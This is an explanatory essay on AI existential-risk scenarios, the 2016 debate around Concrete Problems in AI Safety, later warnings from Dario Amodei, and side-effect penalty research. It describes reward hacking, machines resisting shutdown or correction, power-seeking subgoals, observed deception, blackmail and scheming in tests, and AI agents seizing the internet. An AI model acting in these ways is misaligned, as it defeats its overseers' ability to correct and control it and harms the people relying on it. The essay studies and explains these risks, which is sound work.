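# AI doomsday scenarios and the case for concrete safety research now

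## The catastrophe scenarios and how they were argued over in 2016

An AI doomsday scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The press uses this phrase, but researchers in the field more often speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. That term also covers nuclear winter and large meteor strikes. For decades the subject interested science-fiction writers and a few academics. It became a public controversy between 2014 and 2016, when a philosopher's book on it sold widely, several famous people issued warnings, and AI researchers, companies and governments had to decide what, if anything, to do about machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

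### How the scenario runs

Most of the AI that drew attention in those years came from machine learning, which means building software by fitting it to data or feedback instead of writing every rule by hand. The developer scores the software's behaviour with a formula called the objective function, and training pushes the software towards the highest score it can reach. The score might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets right, or the share of games won by a program that plays the board game Go. Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which the software acts in a real or simulated environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can.

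The scenario starts when developers make the ordinary mistake of writing an objective function that leaves out some of the things people care about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, described the result mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If the outcome depends on n variables and the objective on only k of them, where k < n, a system that optimises the objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Damage to those variables doesn't lower the score, so wrecking one of them raises the score whenever it yields even slightly more of what the objective measures.

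Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, retell an example from a textbook. A designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up, but the robot can also empty its container. It therefore gets the best score by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up. The designer should have scored how clean the floor was. The harm here is trivial because anyone who sees the robot doing this can switch it off and write a better scoring formula.

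The later steps of the scenario remove that remedy. All AI in 2016 was narrow, meaning that each system did only particular tasks. General AI would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, the level beyond that, as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He pointed out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was clever only at chess.

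One proposed route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, faster than people can follow. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses it as an equation, which Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows, dI/dt, equals O/R, where O is the "optimization power" (roughly, effort) that goes into improving the system and R is its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve further). While human developers do the work, O depends on how many of them there are. After a crossover point, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially; if R falls, it grows faster still.

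Skeptics disputed different parts of this fraction. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for doing many mental tasks well with many separate modules, so no single project could leave the rest of the world behind by improving one thing. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, used funding as a proxy for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology brings faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI research, which would mean that R rises. Brundage admired the book but thought that it "hardly settles the issue". The scenario only requires systems to become more capable than the people who are supposed to supervise them, whether or not that happens in a sudden explosion.

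The final step in the argument is that engineers who notice the flaw may be unable to turn the system off or rewrite its objective. Russell and colleagues argue that if a system picks the actions that best complete its task, then avoiding anything that would stop it from pursuing the task is "a natural subgoal". A vacuum cleaner, for example, can't collect dirt without power. Gaining information, resources and freedom of action would be subgoals too, because they help with almost any task. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, there is little reason to expect a sufficiently clever machine to see that its objective is silly and drop it. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make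 paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal.

These scenarios do not require the machine to hate anyone or to be conscious. The physicist Stephen Hawking made this point in a public question-and-answer session in 2015, saying that the danger "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without bearing any grudge against ants. Part of the session appears in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks.

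The step about correction has the least support. It assumes a system that chooses actions by their effect on a fixed goal across many kinds of situations. In 2016 nobody had built a general system like that or knew whether training would produce one. Russell and colleagues were aware of this and asked for research into the conditions under which such subgoals arise, including experiments on simple systems that display them.

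### From a philosophy book to the headlines

*Superintelligence* caused a stir among academics and then, more surprisingly, reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to *Artificial intelligence*, Thornhill's (2016) *Financial Times* profile of Bostrom. Bill Gates recommended the book. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, an article in The Conversation, also quotes Musk's guess that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

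In January 2015 about 70 researchers spent three days discussing AI safety at a meeting in Puerto Rico that was closed to reporters. The meeting produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The short, mild letter recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and its strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls". More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Bostrom, Musk and Hawking. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed too, though they would soon be among the best-known critics of the doomsday scenarios. Ryan Calo, a law professor who would later argue for attention to present harms, also signed, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence*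 (2015).

The document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which shares the letter's title, divides the research into two halves. The short-term half covers jobs, the law of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, followed by four technical subjects: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (ensuring that those requirements are the right ones), security and control. The long-term half covers the same four subjects for systems with human-like breadth. Near the end, it discusses an intelligence explosion and cites an earlier expert panel that reported "overall skepticism" about the prospect but still wanted more research.

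Several news outlets misrepresented the open letter. CNET's headline was *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), and the article opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it said this was still decades away. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but the signatories had made no such pledge. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) described a deal "to keep AI from ending humanity" and included a picture of the Terminator. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) summarised the letter fairly, listing loss of control as one concern alongside indiscriminate weapons and liability for driverless cars.

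The angriest response to the coverage was Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which accused journalists of lying. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the institute's letter, told the magazine that its purpose was to calm the hysteria and raise more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software that digs too deep into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence. But after Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, citing scenarios in which civilisation does not recover, the magazine added a correction of sorts, in which the writer conceded having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The headlines were wrong about the institute's letter, but some of the people behind it did worry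 about superintelligence, and had chosen to include that concern in a broader programme that colleagues who did not share it could sign.

### What AI could do at the time

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. When Bostrom's book came out two years earlier, this was forecast to take another decade. Image recognition had also improved quickly. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* reported that self-driving cars had covered nearly two million miles on public roads.

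People who built such systems saw their weaknesses every day. Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google before joining OpenAI, a research laboratory founded in 2015. In a podcast that Ariel Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei explained that a recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers against a clean background could come close to a human listener but did terribly with accents or noise. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, partly, Amodei thought, because its training pictures showed mostly white people. The software had no way to detect that an image was unfamiliar. Amodei also said that "we are nowhere near" general AI systems with the range of human behaviour.

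Selman had been just as doubtful the year before. He thought machines might match people at vision or speech within 10 or 20 years, but that it was "much less clear" whether they would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, and that the barriers might be fundamental. A researcher whose speech recogniser failed in a noisy room had some reason to find talk of superintelligence bizarre. AlphaGo was a reason to take such talk more seriously, since it showed how badly experts could misjudge the pace of progress, but it could only play Go.

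### The year in order

- On 19 January ITIF (2016), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its mocking annual "Luddite Award" to the people raising alarms about AI.
- In March AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a result that revived the old fears, as Slate's *The Threats That Artificial Intelligence Researchers Actually Worry About* (2016) observed some weeks later.
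- On 26 April the editors of the journal *Nature* took up the question of which fears were legitimate in *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016).
- Between May and July the White House held four public workshops on AI, one of them, in Pittsburgh, on safety and control.
- In June six researchers proposed a programme of testable safety research, Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).
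- On 14 July the *Financial Times* published its profile of Bostrom, who said that the world needed hard work more than "ringing the bell and screaming".
- On 1 September a panel convened by Stanford University issued its report on AI and life in 2030.
- On 20 September Etzioni published a survey of AI researchers about superintelligence in *MIT Technology Review*.
- On 12 October the White House released its own report on the future of AI.
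- On 13 October Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* for more attention to the effects of systems already in use.
- On 2 November Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in *MIT Technology Review*.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Conn watched all four White House workshops and came away puzzled. Researchers kept insisting that the talks should deal only with short-term issues and that nobody needed to think about superintelligence yet. But when they described their own work, they brought up "control, and transparency, and bias", which Conn noted are also problems for advanced AI.

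Conn's *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (2016), an earlier report, covers the first two workshops. Etzioni opened the series by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with general AI later and that jobs and privacy should come first. When someone in the audience pressed him, he added that as software grows more complex "we will see more unexpected behavior". Crawford spoke about accountability for programs that work as black boxes. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, said that learning systems often fail in ways that people do not. Stephen Smith, who was designing traffic lights to anticipate traffic, said that an early version did not account for pedestrians.

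Smith's traffic lights, designed for drivers without considering pedestrians, exactly match the first step of the doomsday scenario, a flawed objective. They don't match the later steps, because the engineers could see what was missing and the lights couldn't stop them from fixing it. Conn worked for an organisation concerned with extreme risks and had a motive for connecting the speakers' examples to the doomsday scenario. The examples do support that connection for the flawed objective, but they are not evidence about a system that outgrows its makers' control.

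Part of the confusion came from the words "near-term" and "long-term". People used them to sort problems by date, by the amount of damage and by whether anyone could study them yet, as if the three always went together. A badly written objective function was both near-term and long-term, because a graduate student could already run experiments on it but its worst consequences, if Bostrom was right, lay far ahead. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek had drawn a more useful distinction in a 2014 article, quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". These are two different problems, and timing matters only because the second would need more capable machines.

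Much of the argument over dates answered a claim that few of the worried had made, that catastrophe was near. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, mocked the fear of "a looming artificial intelligence apocalypse", and Andrew Ng of Baidu compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Bostrom's argument was about an eventual danger. His book allows for decades of further work before highly intelligent systems exist, and recommends starting early because making them safe might take that long. Brundage complained that one opinion piece after another tried to refute Bostrom's argument by listing what AI could not yet do. Ng's comparison does contain a serious point, since effort is limited and one can start on a problem too soon. Conn granted that effort is limited but still found it odd to refuse to solve a present problem merely because it would also matter later.

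Critics also divided the participants into engineers and outsiders. *Popular Science* objected to the endless repetition of warnings from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom did AI research, and Selman thought that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood the problem of complexity "a little better" than newcomers. The criticism was fair about Musk and Hawking, but it doesn't describe the wider disagreement, since Russell was as much of an insider as anyone in the field and Hanson, one of the sharpest doubters, was an economist. The letter's signatures are weak evidence for either side, because LeCun and Etzioni signed without accepting the doomsday scenario, and any number of the others may have done the same.

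Prospect's *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality* reported a worry among researchers that speculation about superintelligence would discredit the wider effort to develop AI responsibly. Science-fiction imagery such as the Terminator pictures gave them grounds for this worry. It also misled readers about the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, which does not involve machines rebelling. Amodei made a better version of the complaint. He found Bostrom's work thought-provoking and did not rule out extreme outcomes, but he wanted problems on which researchers could test a hypothesis and find it wrong. That is a sound reason for choosing one experiment over another, but it is not evidence that a danger is unreal, because in 2016 nobody could have collected data on machines far more capable than people.

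*Nature*'s editorial shows how hard it was to escape these pairs of opposites, even with the best intentions. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* describes it as a scathing reply to ITIF's award. *Nature*'s editors wrote that machines might improve themselves beyond human control and have interests that did not match ours, an extreme scenario that "cannot be discounted". They also called it misleading to dismiss all concerns about AI as concerns about that scenario. They were defending both kinds of worry, but the "more immediate risks" they listed were surveillance, attacks on cities and industries that rely too heavily on AI, and weapons that decide alone whom to kill. Apart from the weapons, these are mostly dangers from what people do with AI. The doomsday scenario begins with the possibility that a system fails to do what its makers intended. Etzioni, Domingos and Smith had all encountered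 that possibility, but it does not fit well into either category.

Four positions had taken shape by the end of 2016. Supporters of concrete research thought the best response to long-term concerns was testable work on the failures of present systems. Others thought catastrophic AI risk deserved priority for its own sake, even if it was distant or uncertain. A third group thought the fears were unfounded and that spreading them could hold back an enormously beneficial technology. A fourth wanted to address the harm AI was already doing to people first.

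## The case for concrete research instead of alarm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the main statement by supporters of concrete research, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. Amodei and colleagues noted that much of the public discussion of accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly written objectives. They did not set out to refute these scenarios, but argued that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme cases, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Chris Olah, Amodei's main co-author, announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research.

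Together with the interview that Amodei gave in August 2016, these texts contain an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The extreme scenarios are instances of general failures, such as training a system on the wrong objective.
2. Those failures already happen in small forms.
3. Research advances when people can test a guess and correct it.
4. Therefore work on present failures is the best available preparation for the extreme cases, and arguing over scenarios adds little.

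### Which parts depend on evidence

The claim that the scenarios are instances of general failures is partly a matter of classification. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has the wrong objective by definition. Amodei said in Conn's podcast that if a system more powerful than people had the problems described in the paper, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios" in Bostrom's work. Nobody could settle in 2016 the empirical question of whether a failure in such a system would have the same causes and remedies as today's failures. The classification also fits some steps of the scenario better than others. A bad objective becomes a catastrophe only if people can't correct it, and Amodei and colleagues gave a single parenthesis to machines that resist being shut down, calling this "an interesting problem in its own right".

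Such failures already happen, as Google's photo software and Smith's traffic lights show, but these were small. Olah called the paper's five problems "minor issues today", and Amodei and colleagues conceded that engineers had handled many safety problems with ad hoc fixes. They expected such fixes to stop being enough because developers were turning to reinforcement learning, putting systems into more complicated surroundings, where there is more to damage, and giving them more autonomy. A speech recogniser only produces text for somebody to read, whereas a program that runs an industrial process can do harm before anyone steps in. Amodei and colleagues also acknowledged that a system may have to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat its objective in a dangerous way. If so, researchers in 2016 could experiment only on the harmless version of the problem and had to guess at the dangerous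 one.

The premise about testing is a generalisation from the history of science. Amodei described an "empirical feedback loop" in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds one part of it but not another, and tries again. For example, the paper proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and then checking, on noisy or accented speech, whether it becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes. Recognisers at the time were usually overconfident in their mistakes, so researchers had a definite result to improve on.

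Repeated testing works only if people can still run the next test after one fails. Andrew Critch raised this with the White House on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of advanced AI, in comments that appear in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Critch agreed that in data science it is often faster to build something and see what happens than to reason from first principles. But he thought nobody should approach the final development of superintelligent machines that way, and he wanted a theory that people could apply before running such a machine, even in a test. His argument is a reason to doubt that experiments alone will be enough at that final stage, though it does not count against experiments on a speech recogniser.

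Even if all three premises are true, they show only that work on present failures helps. Neither the paper nor the blog post compares this work with alternatives, such as Critch's theory or legal limits on what companies may build, so they don't establish that it is the best available preparation. Amodei and colleagues claimed only that their kind of research was "likely to be robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. Amodei told Conn's listeners that his difference with Bostrom's camp was "tactical", that extreme scenarios might come eventually, and that he was glad somebody was thinking about them. He wanted researchers to stick to the kinds of systems that existed "for now".

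### The charge of imprecision

Amodei and colleagues support their complaint about speculation by citing reviews of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One is *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* by Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University. Davis pointed out that Bostrom gives no date or probability for the arrival of superintelligence, although Bostrom belongs to the school of thought that expresses beliefs as probabilities. Davis had to guess from the book's tone that Bostrom put the chance at one half or more.

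Davis also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Bostrom's growth equation needs such a quantity, and Davis thought the case for expecting a rapid leap past human ability was much weaker without it. Engineers can measure a machine's speed and memory, but nobody knows how these relate to intelligence. Davis wrote that a machine with a tenth of another's speed can still do everything the faster one does, but takes ten times as long.

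MIRI's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, argues that Davis was attacking claims stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom had never written that intelligence could be infinite, that it would bring omnipotence, or that building a generally intelligent machine would be easy. The correction is reasonable, but it doesn't supply the missing date or probability. An author who doesn't know when something will happen is right not to invent a year, but without a date or probability, readers can't tell which observations would count against the book. This kind of imprecision bothered Amodei and colleagues.

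Davis did not draw the same conclusion from it, however. He wrote that he had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, modelled on biologists' guidelines for recombinant DNA research. He added that such limits need not affect any work in the foreseeable future. So someone can find the scenarios badly argued and still be open to a remedy far more drastic than a research programme.

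### An earlier version with two separate efforts

Most of the argument was in print eight months before the paper, in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). Thomas Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, and Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president, directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. They doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible, writing that it ran counter to what computer scientists understood about computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They allowed that systems that redesign themselves might make significant jumps in ability.

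They also described a route to disaster that doesn't require superintelligence. Somebody might give an autonomous system control of dangerous resources such as weapons, a large part of the world's financial markets or equipment that synthesises biological molecules, without careful supervision or a reliable way to stop it. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

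They argued that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control, even if they judge the risk to be very small and distant, but that nearer problems deserved more attention. They listed software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine follows too literally, confusion when control passes between a machine and a person, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They named the problem of literal instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. For example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. They wrote that many of the stories about superintelligence out of control "are variations on this theme". They proposed building systems that work out what people intend and stop to ask when they are unsure.

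Dietterich and Horvitz treated loss of control and the nearer problems as separate efforts and ranked one above the other. Amodei and colleagues proposed that the same experiments could serve both. Their approach is more attractive because nobody has to choose, but it is also riskier, because present failures may teach little about far more capable systems. In that case, under Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 advice, some people would still be working on those systems directly.

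### Agreement on topics, not on reasons

Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the paper on the day it came out. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), she called it a "milestone" and thought its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Oren Etzioni, who had criticised talk of AI's dangers as too vague for engineers to use, told MIT Technology Review that these were "the right people asking the right questions", but that nobody yet knew whether the experiments would be useful in practice.

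Bostrom's response came in a submission to the White House, which MIRI reprinted in part. He recommended four "shovel ready" topics that held special promise for long-term concerns:

- Scalable oversight, or keeping a system's behaviour as intended when feedback becomes rare or stops.
- Interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist when people interfere with it.
- Reward hacking, or preventing destructive shortcuts that satisfy the letter of an objective.
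- Value learning, or working out what users want without asking them directly, even when they are not perfectly rational.

Scalable oversight and reward hacking are on the paper's list under the same names. The paper presents value learning as one possible way to avoid harmful side effects, and it covers interruptibility in the parenthesis about shutdown. Its bibliography includes all of Bostrom's sources for reward hacking, value learning and interruptibility. For scalable oversight, he cited Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper. Bostrom left out safe exploration and distributional shift, the two problems on which machine-learning researchers had already done the most work. He gave interruptibility its own heading, and it corresponds to the step in the doomsday scenario where people try to turn the machine off.

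Some of the praise came from interested parties. Google and its sister company X recommended the paper to the White House, but three of the paper's six authors worked at Google. The Future of Life Institute's grant programme had supported Christiano. Praise from Etzioni and Bostrom is better evidence of agreement, because they disagreed about almost everything else.

They agreed on a list of things to study. Bostrom wanted the research because of what superintelligence might do. Alex Kozak of X wanted it for "better and safer real-world products". Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and said the research was urgent, but in the same submission he reported that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. He thought losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine. The Future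 of Life Institute wanted more money for the paper's agenda and for MIRI's far more theoretical one.

Olah introduced the paper's five problems as "long-term research questions", while his co-author Amodei accepted Conn's description of the paper as focused on shorter-term issues. This ambiguity was useful because readers could support the work whether they cared only about cleaning robots or only about extinction. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and conducted most of the podcast interview, thought this was what the field needed. He had seen many AI researchers react badly to the emphasis on superintelligence. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) suggested that debating whether short-term or long-term AI deserved more attention would make sense only if the two were fundamentally distinct issues.

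The White House took a similar position in October, when its technology committee concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy because the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The committee thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. This is sound advice when the only decision is which research to fund. It is less useful when somebody proposes delaying or banning a powerful system, because a government's decision may then depend on how seriously it takes the fears.

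### Publishable problems and decisive ones

A programme that everyone can accept may end up choosing problems because they make good papers, and the problems that decide whether advanced AI is safe may be harder to publish on. Amodei came close to conceding this. He told Conn's listeners that his colleagues liked the paper because it posed the problem so that "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it".

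Amodei hoped that "normal dynamics" would balance the field. Interesting results would draw people into safety research, and if a topic became overcrowded, some of them would move elsewhere. He admitted that this might be too optimistic. His immediate aim was to get some good technical work done, since too few people had been working on safety a year earlier, and he did not mind if a large part of the field left the subject to others. Baum was less confident, replying that in his experience researchers don't always go where the need is greatest and too many of them crowd into one popular area. Amodei said only that he hoped the problems would be solved as more people worked on them.

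Amodei's "normal dynamics" deal with overcrowding better than with the choice of problems. Researchers who leave a crowded topic may move to another one where results come easily, and a vital question with no obvious first experiment would still have nobody working on it. The overlap with Bostrom's list is a better defence, because he had every reason to choose problems for their bearing on catastrophe and he chose two of the same five. Interruptibility, the topic the paper treated most lightly, was publishable too, since Google DeepMind and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had just produced a paper on it. In 2016, at least, the publishable problems and the important ones overlapped a good deal.

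Two of the 2016 authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, helped write a new agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It again offered a short list of problems "ready for research", this time four of them, including monitoring systems for hazards. But the tone was more urgent. Large new models had raised new safety problems, and the group thought safety should be "a leading research priority" for machine learning.

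### Amodei's warnings in 2026

By 2026 Amodei was running Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was himself warning the public about catastrophe, but he had kept much of his earlier attitude to evidence. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticises "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power and destroy humanity, calling it "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives". In his experience, clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out to be wrong. The models his company studies pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal as the theory assumes.

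But Amodei now discusses catastrophe himself. He lists behaviour that researchers have seen in AI systems, including deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking the software environment. He expects some bad behaviour in future systems to be both persistent and destructive. He argues that the danger does not depend on any particular story being right, because the combination of intelligence, independent action, coherence and poor controllability is "a recipe for existential danger". He considers misalignment (when a system pursues aims its makers did not intend) "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", though he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

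Amodei also uses a scenario to make the case. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, hoping to "jolt people awake". In 2016 he thought arguing over scenarios added little, and he advised researchers to stick to systems like those already built. He can fairly reply that this advice was only "for now", and that he believes AI this powerful could be only a year or two away. But he evidently sees more value in arguing over scenarios than he did then.

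Amodei's policy proposals changed faster than his view of the evidence. In January he favoured limited rules, with stronger ones to follow if stronger evidence of danger appeared. He thought it untenable to slow the technology substantially because authoritarian countries would carry on. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that the measures Anthropic and others had backed so far, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "are not enough". By September he was calling for a slowdown, warning that masses of AI agents outside anyone's control could seize the internet in as little as six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). He repeated the call in a television interview (CBS News, *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*).

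Critics who were more worried than Amodei faulted both the January essay and the September warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the January essay cast its author as the reasonable man between two extremes and dismissed anyone who spoke too plainly. The columnist Parmy Olson thought even the call for a slowdown did not go far enough. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) pointed out that Amodei had acknowledged that researchers still understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

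Amodei is one of six authors, and his change of emphasis does not show what the other five think. He also has a commercial interest that could bias him in either direction, since a slowdown would cost his company money while a frightening warning advertises how powerful its products are. His best evidence is the misbehaviour researchers have observed in tests, the kind of evidence he asked for in 2016. The six-month warning is weaker by the same standard. It contains a date, unlike Bostrom's book, but six uneventful months would not disprove a claim that something "could" happen in "as little as" six months.

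## The five research problems proposed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where a designer's plan goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer writes the wrong objective function, so that even a perfect learner would do harm. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the designer knows the right objective but has too little time or money to check it often, which leaves the system to guess between checks. The other two problems come from learning and can occur even when the objective is right. Safe exploration is about preventing damage while the system is still trying things out, and distributional shift is about a system applying what it learned in a setting where it no longer holds. An imaginary office-cleaning robot, which Amodei described on Conn's podcast as "kind of a parable", illustrates all five.

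### Side effects

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in the shortest path. If the designer rewards only the delivery, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward and a detour takes time. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything in the room that it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted one general term in the objective to cover all such damage. They expected disruptions to be bad on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

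The simplest general term is a penalty for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it out in full, and with a slight change of symbols the robot maximises

R − λ · d(s, b)

Here R is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the room, b is a baseline state, d is the distance between s and b, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily change counts.

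Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for taking the detour round the vase, and a broken vase counts as a distance of 1. The direct route scores 10 − λ and the detour scores 9, so the robot takes the detour when λ is greater than 1. If λ is 0.5, it breaks the vase and scores 9.5.

A very large λ causes a different problem, because moving the box is also a change. If that change also counts as a distance of 1, the detour scores 9 − λ and standing still scores 0, so the robot never moves the box when λ is above 9. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) interpret λ loosely as a measure of how wrong the designer thinks R might be. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system does something useful. In this example, the robot would start work when λ fell just below 9, and the vase would be safe. *Calibrating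 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a more recent method that adjusts λ while the system is in use.

The choice of baseline matters even more than λ. One obvious baseline is the state of the room when the robot started work. If a colleague then moves a chair to the window, the room no longer matches the baseline and the robot loses points, even though it did nothing. It can win them back by returning the chair. Amodei and colleagues recognized that such a robot would resist every source of change, including other people. Krakovna and colleagues produced the effect in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the software took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, even though this didn't help it reach its own goal any sooner.

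An inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The colleague would have moved the chair anyway, so the robot loses no points for the chair's new position. However, somebody still has to define "doing nothing", because going limp could be dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box.

The inaction baseline also creates a bad incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their simulations, the software earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the software had done nothing, so the penalty treats an intact vase as a deviation and deducts points at every step. Under many versions of the penalty, the best plan is to lift the vase, collect the reward and put it back on the belt.

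Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action's effects with what would have happened if the system had skipped only that action. That works for the vase, provided the comparison extends far enough ahead to catch delayed effects. It works less well for a car carrying coffee on a winding road. If the driving software did nothing at any given moment, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the software receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving properly.

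Distance is also hard to define. A spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how a programmer describes the room. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings instead, using a standard measure from information theory, but found that it gave absurd results. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

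Turner and colleagues replace distance with the change in what the system could still achieve. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. They generate random goals, estimate how well the system could pursue each one after an action and after doing nothing, and add up the differences. Five random goals were enough in one of their toy environments. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses because a system that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

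Russell's system, which pushes the variables missing from its objective to extreme values, is the catastrophic version of the broken vase. MIRI's research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), gives an example in which researchers ask an advanced system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The system proposes covering the world in robotic laboratories that work quickly but do great damage to the biosphere.

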